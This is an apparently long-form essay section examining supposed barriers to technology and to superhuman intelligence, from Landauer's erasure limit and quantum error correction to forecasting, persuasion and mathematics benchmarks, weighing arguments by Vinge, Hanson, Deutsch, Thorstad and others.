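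In that 1961 paper, Landauer asked which operations have to produce heat. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1; afterwards it is always 0. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which requires at least kT ln 2 of heat. An operation that swaps 0 and 1 loses no information, so this argument sets no minimum heat for it. But most logic does lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In Physics Today (1991), Landauer said that ordinary computing throws information away very often.

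In 1961 Landauer still thought that useful computing had to do this. A machine could keep a record of everything it would otherwise discard, but the record would fill its memory, and clearing it would cost the energy that the machine had saved. Bennett found a way round this in 1973, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*:

1. The machine runs the calculation forwards and records its history.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
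3. It runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the history step by step and leaves only the original input and the copied answer.

The machine erases nothing, because each entry in the history disappears when the machine reverses the step that produced it. A calculation of n steps takes a little over 2n steps and needs memory for n records, though Bennett showed that splitting the calculation into stages can greatly reduce the memory needed. In principle, a machine that works slowly enough can use far less than kT of energy per step.

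Von Neumann mistakenly supposed that every step of a computation must dissipate as much energy as erasing a bit. The limit on erasure has survived, and Bennett (2002), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, extends it to any step that merges two paths of a calculation. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit as the position of a microscopic bead in a pair of laser traps. When they erased it slowly, the heat released approached the predicted minimum, kT ln 2. Theorists still argue about the foundations. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) returns to an older view, that the unavoidable entropy increase comes when a machine acquires information. The demon is an imaginary creature that sorts molecules to get free work from heat, and neither side expects it to succeed.

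Reversible hardware has been slow to arrive. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed logic gates whose outputs uniquely determine their inputs, which Works in Progress describes as a crucial step from theory to reality. In 2025 the company Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered part of the energy its circuits used. For 75 years this barrier has mattered much more to theorists than to people building computers, and there has been little pressure to go further because present machines use far more energy than the limit. A Rubin data centre uses 70 femtojoules for each four-bit operation, about 24 million times kT ln 2.

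### Noise in quantum computers

The bits of a quantum computer, called qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly and so break widely used codes. But heat and stray fields easily disturb these combinations. If each step of a calculation goes wrong once in a thousand times, the chance that a billion steps run without an error is about e<sup>−1,000,000</sup>.

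Several distinguished physicists concluded that large quantum computers were unlikely. Landauer suggested that papers on the subject should carry a warning that the scheme "probably will not work". In their 1996 article *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?*, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond expected error correction to become extremely difficult beyond a few operations, unless someone discovered new physics. None of the three claimed that a law of nature forbade the machines.

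An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't carry over to qubits, for several reasons:

- nobody can copy an unknown quantum state;
- reading a qubit destroys the combination it holds;
- a qubit can go wrong by any small amount, whereas an ordinary bit either flips or doesn't.

All of that is true. The mistake was to think that correcting an error requires copying or reading the data. Shor published a method in 1995 that does neither, and Andrew Steane found another soon afterwards.

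A simplified version uses three qubits. The state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b give the proportions of 0 and 1, becomes a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. This is one state spread over three qubits, so none of them holds a copy. The machine checks only whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If neither pair agrees, the middle qubit has flipped, and the machine flips it back. The checks locate the error without revealing anything about a and b, and they turn a partial flip into either a whole flip or none. The correction fails only when at least two qubits flip. If each qubit flips independently 1 per cent of the time, this happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. Shor's full method uses nine qubits because quantum states can also go wrong in another way.

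The checks are themselves noisy, but in the late 1990s several groups proved that adding qubits can still make the overall error rate as low as one likes, if the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold and the errors are independent enough. The noise therefore doesn't have to be almost zero. For some later designs, the threshold is around 1 per cent.

Google's quantum team reported in 2024 that it had crossed the threshold for stored data. It protected one qubit's worth of information with 3-by-3, 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 grids of data qubits. Each increase in size roughly halved the error rate, and information in the largest grid lasted 2.4 times as long as in the best single qubit. If that trend continued, reaching an error rate of one in a million would require a 27-by-27 grid, or 1,457 qubits including those that check for errors. In 2025 a Harvard-led group combined error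 correction with the main kinds of logic operation on a machine of up to 448 atoms.

A useful machine would need to be much larger. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit key would take nearly a million noisy qubits. The mathematician Gil Kalai still doubts that anyone can build such a machine, because he expects errors to be correlated in ways that defeat error correction. The theorem depends on errors not being correlated in this way, and Google's team found rare bursts of correlated errors, about one an hour. The general argument that noise rules out large quantum computers has failed, but a narrower argument about correlated errors could still be correct.

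### Can a machine build something more complicated than itself?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to design machines better than themselves. People have long suspected that they can't, and von Neumann stated the reasoning in a 1948 lecture. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to read that description and build B. So it seems that A must be more complicated than B, and that each generation should be simpler than the last.

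Von Neumann gave the best-known statement of this barrier and also refuted it. He granted it "some indefinite plausibility" but pointed out that organisms reproduce, and that over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

The existence of life shows that the conclusion is false, but not which step is faulty. A machine that builds copies of itself also seems to face an infinite regress, because it would need a description of itself, which would have to include the description, and so on. Von Neumann designed a machine that avoids this regress. It has a constructor, which builds anything from a description; a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new description into the new machine.

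If this machine is given a description of the constructor, copier and controller, it builds all three, copies the description and inserts the copy into the new machine. The result is identical to the original. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine both follows it as instructions and copies it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though nobody knew its structure until 1953.

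The offspring can also be more complicated than the parent. If the description includes an extra device, F, the parent has only the description of F, while the child has both the description and F itself. The mistake was to assume that a builder must itself have every complex feature of what it builds.

A version of the barrier does hold as a theorem if we measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program with no outside input can't print an object much more complex than the program and its running time together. But this measure has little to do with ability, since a string of random digits scores as high as anything can. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules, and beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. By this measure, its trained network was hardly more complex than the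 short learning program and the random numbers that went into it.

Von Neumann's construction removes an objection to Good's argument, but it gives no reason to expect fast improvement. In his account, better descriptions arise from random errors, as in evolution.

### Barriers that held

Many other barriers have held despite repeated attempts to get past them. People have tried to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, and no claimed machine has passed a proper test. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that creates energy from nothing, and the second law of thermodynamics rules out one that runs solely on heat from surroundings at a single temperature.

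In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Nielsen gave the impossibility of signalling faster than light as an example of a limit that even a dominant AI would face. Under Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to have arrived, after travelling 730 kilometres, about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. A badly connected optical fibre caused most of the discrepancy.

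The halting problem is a different kind of limit, because Alan Turing's 1936 proof of it doesn't depend on any experiment. Suppose a program, the checker, could always tell whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Someone could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given *its* own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. That is impossible, so no program, including a superintelligence that is a program, can answer the question in every case. Such a superintelligence can still answer it in a great many cases, as software that checks other software already does.

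Nielsen's most interesting example concerns a limit that physicists had overlooked. Quantum mechanics was more than 50 years old in 1982 when William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, pointed out that it forbids copying an unknown quantum state. The proof takes three lines:

- Suppose that a machine turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩.
- Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn |0⟩ + |1⟩ into |00⟩ + |11⟩.
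- Two copies of |0⟩ + |1⟩ would be |00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩, which is a different state.

They were responding to a proposal by Nick Herbert for sending signals faster than light, which needed a machine of this sort. Physicists trusted the older barrier, the light-speed limit, so they looked for the flaw in Herbert's design and found a new barrier. James Park had published an equivalent result in 1970, but hardly anyone noticed. Nielsen concluded that even a complete theory of physics may have consequences, including limits, that nobody has worked out. This case fits Vinge's remark that there may be problems nobody has guessed.

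Nielsen overstates another of his examples of real limits. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, a computer is given a short description of an enormous logic circuit and must find the circuit's output. Nielsen wrote that somebody had proved that no classical or quantum computer can solve this problem efficiently, but the proof covers only ordinary computers that don't use randomness. Nobody has ruled out an efficient method for a quantum computer, or even for an ordinary computer that can toss coins, though nearly every expert would be astonished to see one.

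### A test for barriers

These cases suggest asking what kind of claim a barrier is. It may be a well-tested law, a theorem whose premises may not apply, an extrapolation from current engineering, or an infinity in a model used outside its valid range. Each kind fails in a different way, so knowing the kind tells you where to look for a mistake.

| Kind of claim | What to check | One that failed | One that has held |
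|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested law | Do the tests cover this case? | Left-right symmetry in physics | Conservation of energy |
| Theorem | Does the machine satisfy every premise? | Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables | The halting problem |
| Extrapolation from engineering | Could someone replace a part? | 600 miles an hour in level flight | Processor speeds of a few gigahertz |
| Infinity in a model | Do the assumptions hold near the infinity? | Infinite lift at Mach 1 | Infinite energy at the speed of light |

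A law that has passed many tests may still be untested in the case that matters. Until 1956, physicists assumed that the laws of nature are the same for left and right. Then Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that no experiment had checked this for the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactivity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues ran the test and found that the weak force breaks the symmetry. By contrast, conservation of energy has passed tests in every area of physics where people build machines, so a design that relies on an exception will very likely fail.

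A theorem's conclusion is certain only if its premises are true. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that no hidden variables (unobserved facts about particles) could remove chance from quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed too much about how averages combine, but few people read her. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory of the kind the proof was supposed to rule out. People can also apply a correct theorem where it doesn't hold, as when they argued against quantum error correction because quantum states can't be copied.

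People who extrapolate a limit from engineering are predicting that nobody will replace the part that causes it. Such limits can last a long time. Processor clock speeds rose rapidly until about 2005, when chips became too hot to run much faster, and desktop processors still run at only a few gigahertz. No law of physics sets that figure, but two decades of effort and heavy spending have not raised it much. Since then, designers have made computers faster mainly by having them do more at once.

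Infinities are the hardest to judge by appearance. In relativity, a particle of mass m moving at speed v has energy

E = mc<sup>2</sup>/√(1 − v<sup>2</sup>/c<sup>2</sup>)

Einstein's formula for the energy of a moving object has the same form as the Prandtl-Glauert rule, with the speed of light in place of the speed of sound. The Prandtl-Glauert rule gives infinite lift at Mach 1, which is false. Einstein's formula gives infinite energy at the speed of light, which as far as anyone can tell is why no object with mass reaches it. You can't tell from the algebra which infinity to believe, but the Prandtl-Glauert rule assumes small disturbances and becomes inaccurate at about 80 per cent of the speed of sound. Einstein's formula makes no assumption that limits it to lower speeds. It still worked when the LEP collider near Geneva pushed electrons to about 200,000 times their rest energy and within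 about a hundred-billionth of the speed of light.

Many barriers are partly mistaken and partly real. Belief in the sound barrier rested on a false prediction of infinite drag and a reasonable extrapolation from piston engines. Even with the theory corrected, Wimperis's aeroplane would have needed a new engine to exceed 600 miles an hour.

### Is everything else achievable?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that only the laws of nature can be permanent barriers. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he claims that any physical transformation they don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge. He argues that if a transformation were impossible however much anybody knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and such a regularity is either a law or follows from one. The laws of nature would therefore forbid the transformation.

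Deutsch's principle is useful against vague pessimism because anyone who claims that a barrier is permanent must say which law of nature creates it. The principle resembles Vinge's old suggestion that any goal a human could state and measure would become attainable, but Deutsch excludes what the laws of nature forbid, so the counterexamples that Vinge accepted don't apply.

The exception also makes the principle hard to use, because the laws we know may forbid things we don't yet realize they forbid. For example, they forbade copying quantum states for half a century before most physicists knew. In 1998, before Deutsch's book, Nielsen criticized people who say that anything physics allows will become possible and then stop thinking about the future. He wrote that even if they were right, we don't understand what the limits are or how to reach them.

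A further objection is that "the right knowledge" may be impossible to find in practice. Suppose someone has locked a safe with a random 300-bit code that leaves no clues, and trying codes is the only way in. No law of physics forbids typing the correct code, so opening the safe is achievable with the right knowledge, which is the code. But there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible codes, some ten billion for every atom in the observable universe. Deutsch could reply that physics does forbid the search. That seems fair, but then "forbidden" covers limits of time and resources as well as laws, and we have to estimate those limits case by case.

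In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees accepted Deutsch's view that any physical process is computable in principle, but objected that computing something is not the same as understanding it. His point concerns human minds, but a machine might still get useful results from a calculation no person could follow.

### Why fallen barriers prove so little

The sound barrier and similar stories are poor evidence that barriers usually fall, because people remember the barriers that fell more than the ones that held, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. Arthur C. Clarke came close to saying that barriers usually fall in the 1960s, with his rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. He supported the rule with examples of experts whose predictions had failed.

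This selection effect can be very large. If 50 of 1,000 claimed barriers fall, and people remember all of those but only 2 per cent of the other 950, they will remember 50 fallen barriers and 19 standing ones. About 72 per cent of the barriers they remember will have fallen, compared with 5 per cent of all claimed barriers. The four cases in this section can't show how often barriers fall either, because three were chosen for having fallen and the fourth for being well on the way to falling.

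There is also a bias in the other direction, because a false barrier may last by discouraging people from testing it, as von Neumann's proof about hidden variables probably did for 20 years. Nobody can count the false barriers that people still accept for this reason.

Still, no collection of fallen barriers includes a machine that creates energy or a signal that travels faster than light. The selection effect makes this absence informative, because anyone compiling such a collection would love to include one, and people have tried hard to produce them.

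Estimating how often barriers fall requires lists of them made before the outcome was known, and few good ones exist. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or methods of squaring the circle, doubling the cube or trisecting an angle. It had no proof that any of these was impossible. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and mathematicians proved the three geometrical tasks impossible in 1837 and 1882. Four correct judgements are too few to give a rate, and the Academy had chosen problems with a long record of failure. The geometrical proofs also assume an unmarked ruler and a compass, and Archimedes knew how to trisect an angle using a ruler with two marks.

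## Is there a ceiling on intelligence near the human level?

People who say that intelligence can't go far beyond the human level may mean that nothing could be much cleverer than a person. They may instead mean that a cleverer machine would achieve little more than we do, because the important problems are too hard or the world is too unpredictable. Or they may mean that humans could not understand such a machine, which would be a limit on humans and leaves open what the machine could do.

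Before 1998, the people who argued with Vinge about the singularity mostly doubted that anyone could build even a human-level mind. In his replies to the symposium, Vinge noted that the participants most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

### Could anything be much cleverer than a person?

A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would be a strange coincidence. The human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, but no law of physics limits a mind to that power or size. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds able to start a technological civilisation, because we filled that niche by getting there first.

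Computers have already surpassed the best humans in narrow fields such as chess. The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and computer rating lists put the best programs above 3,600. The two scales don't match exactly, because the programs mostly play each other, but a 700-point lead would mean odds of about 56 to 1 in the program's favor.

Speed alone would make a machine superhuman in a weak sense. A human-level mind that ran a thousand times faster would get through a year of thought in under nine hours. Max More, another of the symposium's commentators, doubted that this would change much, because a community of people can divide up the same work. But if each step of the work depends on the one before, a thousand people are not much faster than one. More's stronger point was that speed does not add new abilities, and he recalled Vinge's remark that a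 very fast dog still can't play chess. Alexander Chislenko similarly wrote that if we could model an insect's intelligence today, a million times more computing power would give us only a lot of very fast insects.

More also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and that cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. This is evidence that raising intelligence is hard, but it is weaker evidence about machines. Researchers routinely copy software, change one part and compare the two versions, which nobody can do with a brain.

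A machine might stop improving before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The best possible neural network may make poor use of that chip, the training data may leave out whole subjects, and the AI that starts the process may pass on its flaws. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below an ideal reasoner, and two explosions that began differently could end at different levels. There is no obvious reason for any of these ceilings to be at the human level, though the limits of training data come closest to providing one, because people wrote most of that data.

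### Would humans understand it?

Vinge compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand us. Hanson objected that this assumes every creature is baffled by anything more intelligent than itself. He thought goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express almost any claim and systems with a few fixed abilities, and humans are the first kind. So a person should be able to follow an explanation of a far more capable mind, if slowly. Hanson added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

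Damien Sullivan thought that humans are already general computers, so a superintelligence would be a larger machine of the same kind. He compared a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory to one with 16 megabytes. The larger one can hold bigger problems, but both are general computers, while a wristwatch is a different kind of machine. He imagined a newborn superintelligence that found all of human knowledge as obvious as we find counting and went on to explore further than we have. He still expected a broad-minded human to be able to follow it, given enough time, but conceded that if he was wrong, he might never know.

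"Given enough time" can mean a very long time. A person who carried out one operation a second would need about 1.1 billion years to retrace what one Rubin chip does in a second. Usually nobody has to retrace the computation, because an explanation can be far shorter than the search that produced it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is an encouraging example. Mathematicians found its 166 pages very hard to read, and then two of them rewrote the argument for human readers.

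Some results may have no short explanation. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that any way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue gives all three members of some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. This can be avoided for the numbers from 1 to 7,824. Their proof filled 200 terabytes, which would take a person about 250,000 years to read. Mathematicians understand the method and trust the program that checked the result, but the proof contains no explanation a person could grasp of why the limit falls at 7,825.

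A slow understanding may also come too late. *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the 1998 email list, argues that superintelligence is understandable in principle, but concedes that the detailed understanding might be out of date when it arrives. It compares this to an old chip trying to crack codes that a much newer chip changes every day.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, based partly on an analogy with distributed computer systems. In a later post in Finney and colleagues' exchange, he said he was troubled by how the processes in these systems constantly merge, split and change. If some of the processes had human-level minds, he thought, words such as "self" and "identity" would stop fitting. He expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, "or a goldfish". This is a good reason to expect such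 minds to be strange, but little reason to call them unknowable, since Vinge could describe the strangeness in a few sentences.

Vinge had also been moving towards Hanson's position for five or ten years. He could now imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but sat on top of an enormous unconscious system. It would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to the milder "qualitatively less understandable". By then the two men disagreed mainly about how fast change would come.

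People can also make predictions about a mind they don't understand. Hal Finney pointed out in the same exchange that a butterfly has no idea what a human is, yet is right to treat one as a large animal to avoid. Lice and cockroaches thrive around us with even less insight. Similarly, someone playing against a strong chess program can't predict its moves, or he would play as well as it does, but he can be almost certain that it will win. Such predictions may not offer much comfort, since a butterfly that knows to flee a net still can't anticipate pesticides.

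### How hard are the problems?

The next possibility is that extra intelligence exists but achieves little. Nielsen's example of a limit on even a dominant AI was the Succinct Circuit Value problem, which is to find a circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. Ordinary computers provably can't solve it efficiently in every case. An n-bit description can specify a circuit with roughly 2<sup>n</sup> gates. If finding the output takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, a Rubin chip could handle descriptions of up to 54 bits in one second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at the limit of what physics might allow, is more than 10<sup>34</sup> times as fast, but in the same time it could handle only 168 bits, about three times as many.

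In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to the design of minds, arguing that making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. The difficulty might rise with the square or cube of the intelligence, or exponentially.

A small model shows what these exponents do. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence A takes A<sup>p</sup> units of work in total, and that a mind of intelligence A does A units of work a year. Then A grows at this rate:

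dA/dt = A<sup>2 − p</sup>/p

With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 2, A rises by half a unit a year, so a mind that starts at 1 reaches 51 after a century. With p = 3, the same mind reaches only about 8 in that time. If each extra unit of intelligence doubles the work, growth is slower still, roughly logarithmic. If Naam's exponents are right, they are a serious objection to an explosion, but they only slow growth and don't impose a ceiling.

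The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied to such arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, but a machine with a real-world goal seldom faces the worst case or needs an exact answer. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which appears hopeless in the worst case. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. For a map of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, researchers have found a route within 0.05 per cent of the best possible.

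Gwern's other main point is that a small advantage can be decisive over many rounds. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round will win about 84 per cent of 101-round matches and more than 99.9 per cent of 1,001-round matches. Intractable problems don't protect the less skilled side, because both sides face them. The argument doesn't apply to contests that happen only once, or to those in which the less skilled side starts with so much money or territory that skill can't make up the difference. Ord likewise notes that an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game.

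I think Gwern has the stronger argument on whether there is a ceiling near the human level. Complexity theory limits humans and machines alike, and nothing in it suggests that humans have already reached the largest problems worth solving. It does rule out a machine that can solve any problem just by being clever.

### Chaos and missing information

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecaster who starts with an error δ and can tolerate an error Δ can see ahead for this long:

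T = d log<sub>2</sub>(Δ/δ)

The logarithm makes forecasts hard to extend. Weather forecasts are useful for roughly ten days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the present state of the atmosphere ten times as accurately would add at most about five more. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors on smaller scales grow faster, so each further tenfold improvement would add less time than the one before. The gains then add up to a finite total, and no forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the daily weather beyond roughly two or three weeks.

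This is a real ceiling, and present forecasts are not very far below it. But they rely on supercomputers and satellites. A person with only a barometer and a view of the sky does far worse, so even here the ceiling is above the level of the unaided human mind.

Chaos also makes some systems easier to steer. Because small causes have large effects in these systems, a small push can greatly change their course, provided that someone keeps measuring and correcting. In the early 1980s NASA redirected a spacecraft that had been monitoring the solar wind to a comet. It used small burns and repeated passes of the Moon, in a region where a slight change of speed leads to a very different orbit.

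Intelligence can't replace information that nobody has collected. Suppose one drug helps 50 per cent of patients and another helps 52 per cent. A conventional trial needs about 10,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A brilliant statistician might design a better trial, and a biologist of equal talent might know what evidence to look for, but neither could deduce which drug works better from data that fit either answer.

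Ord applies this to how AI systems learn. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Where a computer can't check the answer, Ord thinks that performance may level off, and that even unlimited computing power might not help with present methods. He also expects gaps where the knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on a particular setting. AlphaZero overcame the shortage of chess data by playing against itself, which worked only because the rules of chess determine who has won.

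### Does software keep up with hardware?

Vinge's candidate for a ceiling was Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. He imagined a series of disasters in which engineers would keep trying to build larger systems, and each would fail from thousands of small faults. Historians would see the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, as the first famous example.

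Vinge also said he would bet on the Counterpoint if people went on building software by deterministic engineering, and on the singularity if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable methods that resembled biology. He guessed that within 10 or 15 years it might be best to describe such systems the way we describe animals. He answered worries about relying on unpredictable machines when lives were at stake by pointing out that people had long relied on dogs.

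By Vinge's test, events have gone towards the singularity, though somewhat later than he guessed. Engineers make a modern language model by setting up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing its rules line by line, and then run experiments to find out what it can do. Vinge called his test an errant speculation guided by intuition, and it shouldn't carry much weight alone, but he did specify a definite alternative, which didn't happen.

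Thorstad offers measurements to support something like the Counterpoint. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, he writes, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years, which few people would accept. The same growth is 25 doublings, or 25 equal steps under the Counterpoint. If software effectiveness were the logarithm of the number of transistors, doubling effectiveness would require squaring the number of transistors. Starting from the 2022 chip, that would take about 10<sup>22</sup> transistors, as many as there are atoms in about half a gram of silicon.

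Thorstad also cites the finding of Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in five fields. If critics object that scores in these fields are poor measures of intelligence, he invites them to supply better measures that do show exponential growth. If they argue that gains were linear because each improvement is harder than the last, he answers that this moves the problem without solving it.

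The five fields differ considerably. For chess and Go, whose ratings are logarithmic, Ord can reply that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially. That meets Thorstad's demand for another measure, but it isn't obvious that we should care about the odds. A player who loses one game in a thousand instead of one in a hundred has about ten times the odds of winning, but few people would say he is ten times as good.

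Ord's reply doesn't work for weather forecasting. Forecasters measure progress in days because people want to know the weather days ahead, and the logarithmic returns come from the atmosphere itself. Exponential effort should therefore bring linear gains at best, whatever scale anyone chooses.

The standard measure for protein folding scores predictions from 0 to 100 by how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. For the hardest proteins in the field's main contest, the winning score rose from below 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, when DeepMind entered a redesigned version of its AlphaFold program. A trend line through earlier results would not have predicted that jump, and faster chips do not explain it. Slow returns on hardware are therefore a ceiling only if nobody finds a better method.

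Thorstad wrote that no one had provided a plausible measure that showed consistent exponential growth. METR has since published one, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, and Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster. The measure covers mainly routine professional work done on a computer, so it doesn't establish how intelligence in general has changed. But it does show that exponential growth in ability can be measured in a unit people find natural, hours of work.

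Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources used to train it, supports Thorstad less than it first appears to. He cites it in a footnote. In a well-known 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, ten times as much computing power reduces a language model's error at predicting text by about 11 per cent. But people want to reduce that error in order to make models more capable. Small reductions have accompanied large changes in what the models can do, and the scaling law doesn't predict the size of those changes.

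### Two predicted ceilings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that machines far surpass people at chess, but thought that few real-world tasks are like chess. They argued that in many fields some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that skilled humans are already close to the minimum. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

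The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, illustrates irreducible error. It is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, the best possible forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.21 on average. One who says 0.6 scores 0.22, so a superintelligence would barely beat a good amateur on events like this.

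But a figure of 70 per cent reflects both the event and what the forecaster knows. If a better-informed forecaster could sort a set of such events into those with a 95 per cent chance and those with a 5 per cent chance, the average score would fall below 0.05. So a machine that reads more sources and notices more in them might reduce error that human forecasters cannot. Chaos and secrecy must set some minimum error for forecasts of political events, but nobody knows what it is.

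In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI on ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of the two. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records) had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. The institute calculated that if the trend continued, AI would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus.

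These results fit the prediction as worded, and would still fit it if AI matched the human score without outperforming it. ForecastBench also includes questions about share prices and the weather, so it doesn't test only geopolitical forecasting. But AI scores are steadily approaching the human score, which gives no reason to think progress will stop there. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right, for the reason they gave, if scores level off just above the human score, and wrong if scores keep rising at the same rate for another year or two.

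The evidence on persuasion gives less support to the idea of a ceiling near the human level. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

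Strictly, neither result contradicts the prediction. Changing someone's opinion in a debate doesn't make them act. People who donate to charity do act, and end up poorer, but they may be glad they gave. A direct test would have to get people to do something they plainly shouldn't, such as hand over a password or buy something worthless, and few ethics committees would allow a realistic version.

The reasoning behind the prediction looks much worse than its wording. Narayanan and Kapoor expected no large gain because they thought trained humans were close to the limit. If professional canvassers were close to the limit of persuasion, nothing could raise nearly three times as much as they do. Self-interest may still be a special barrier that protects people when the stakes are high, even if they are easy to influence when the stakes are low. But that is a different claim, about how well people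 defend themselves and not about how skilled a persuader can be.

### What a full score leaves out

Some apparent ceilings were only gaps in test scores, and several closed quickly. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. Epoch launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best AI system then solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

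The two percentages come from different sets of questions. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors that affected 42 per cent of its problems across all levels. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. The corrections may account for some of the rise, but nowhere near all of it. Errors in an answer key can also create a ceiling on scores that looks like a limit on the system, because the system loses marks for correct answers.

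A different test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about half of 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September the foundation reported results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent on another that uses features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's memory of what has happened so far.

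The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from the harness, since the model and the date are the same. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare different companies' models. The higher figure is more relevant to whether machines can do the task at all, because a model using a harness is still a machine. Either figure refutes a claim made in March that such games would remain beyond AI for years. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence.

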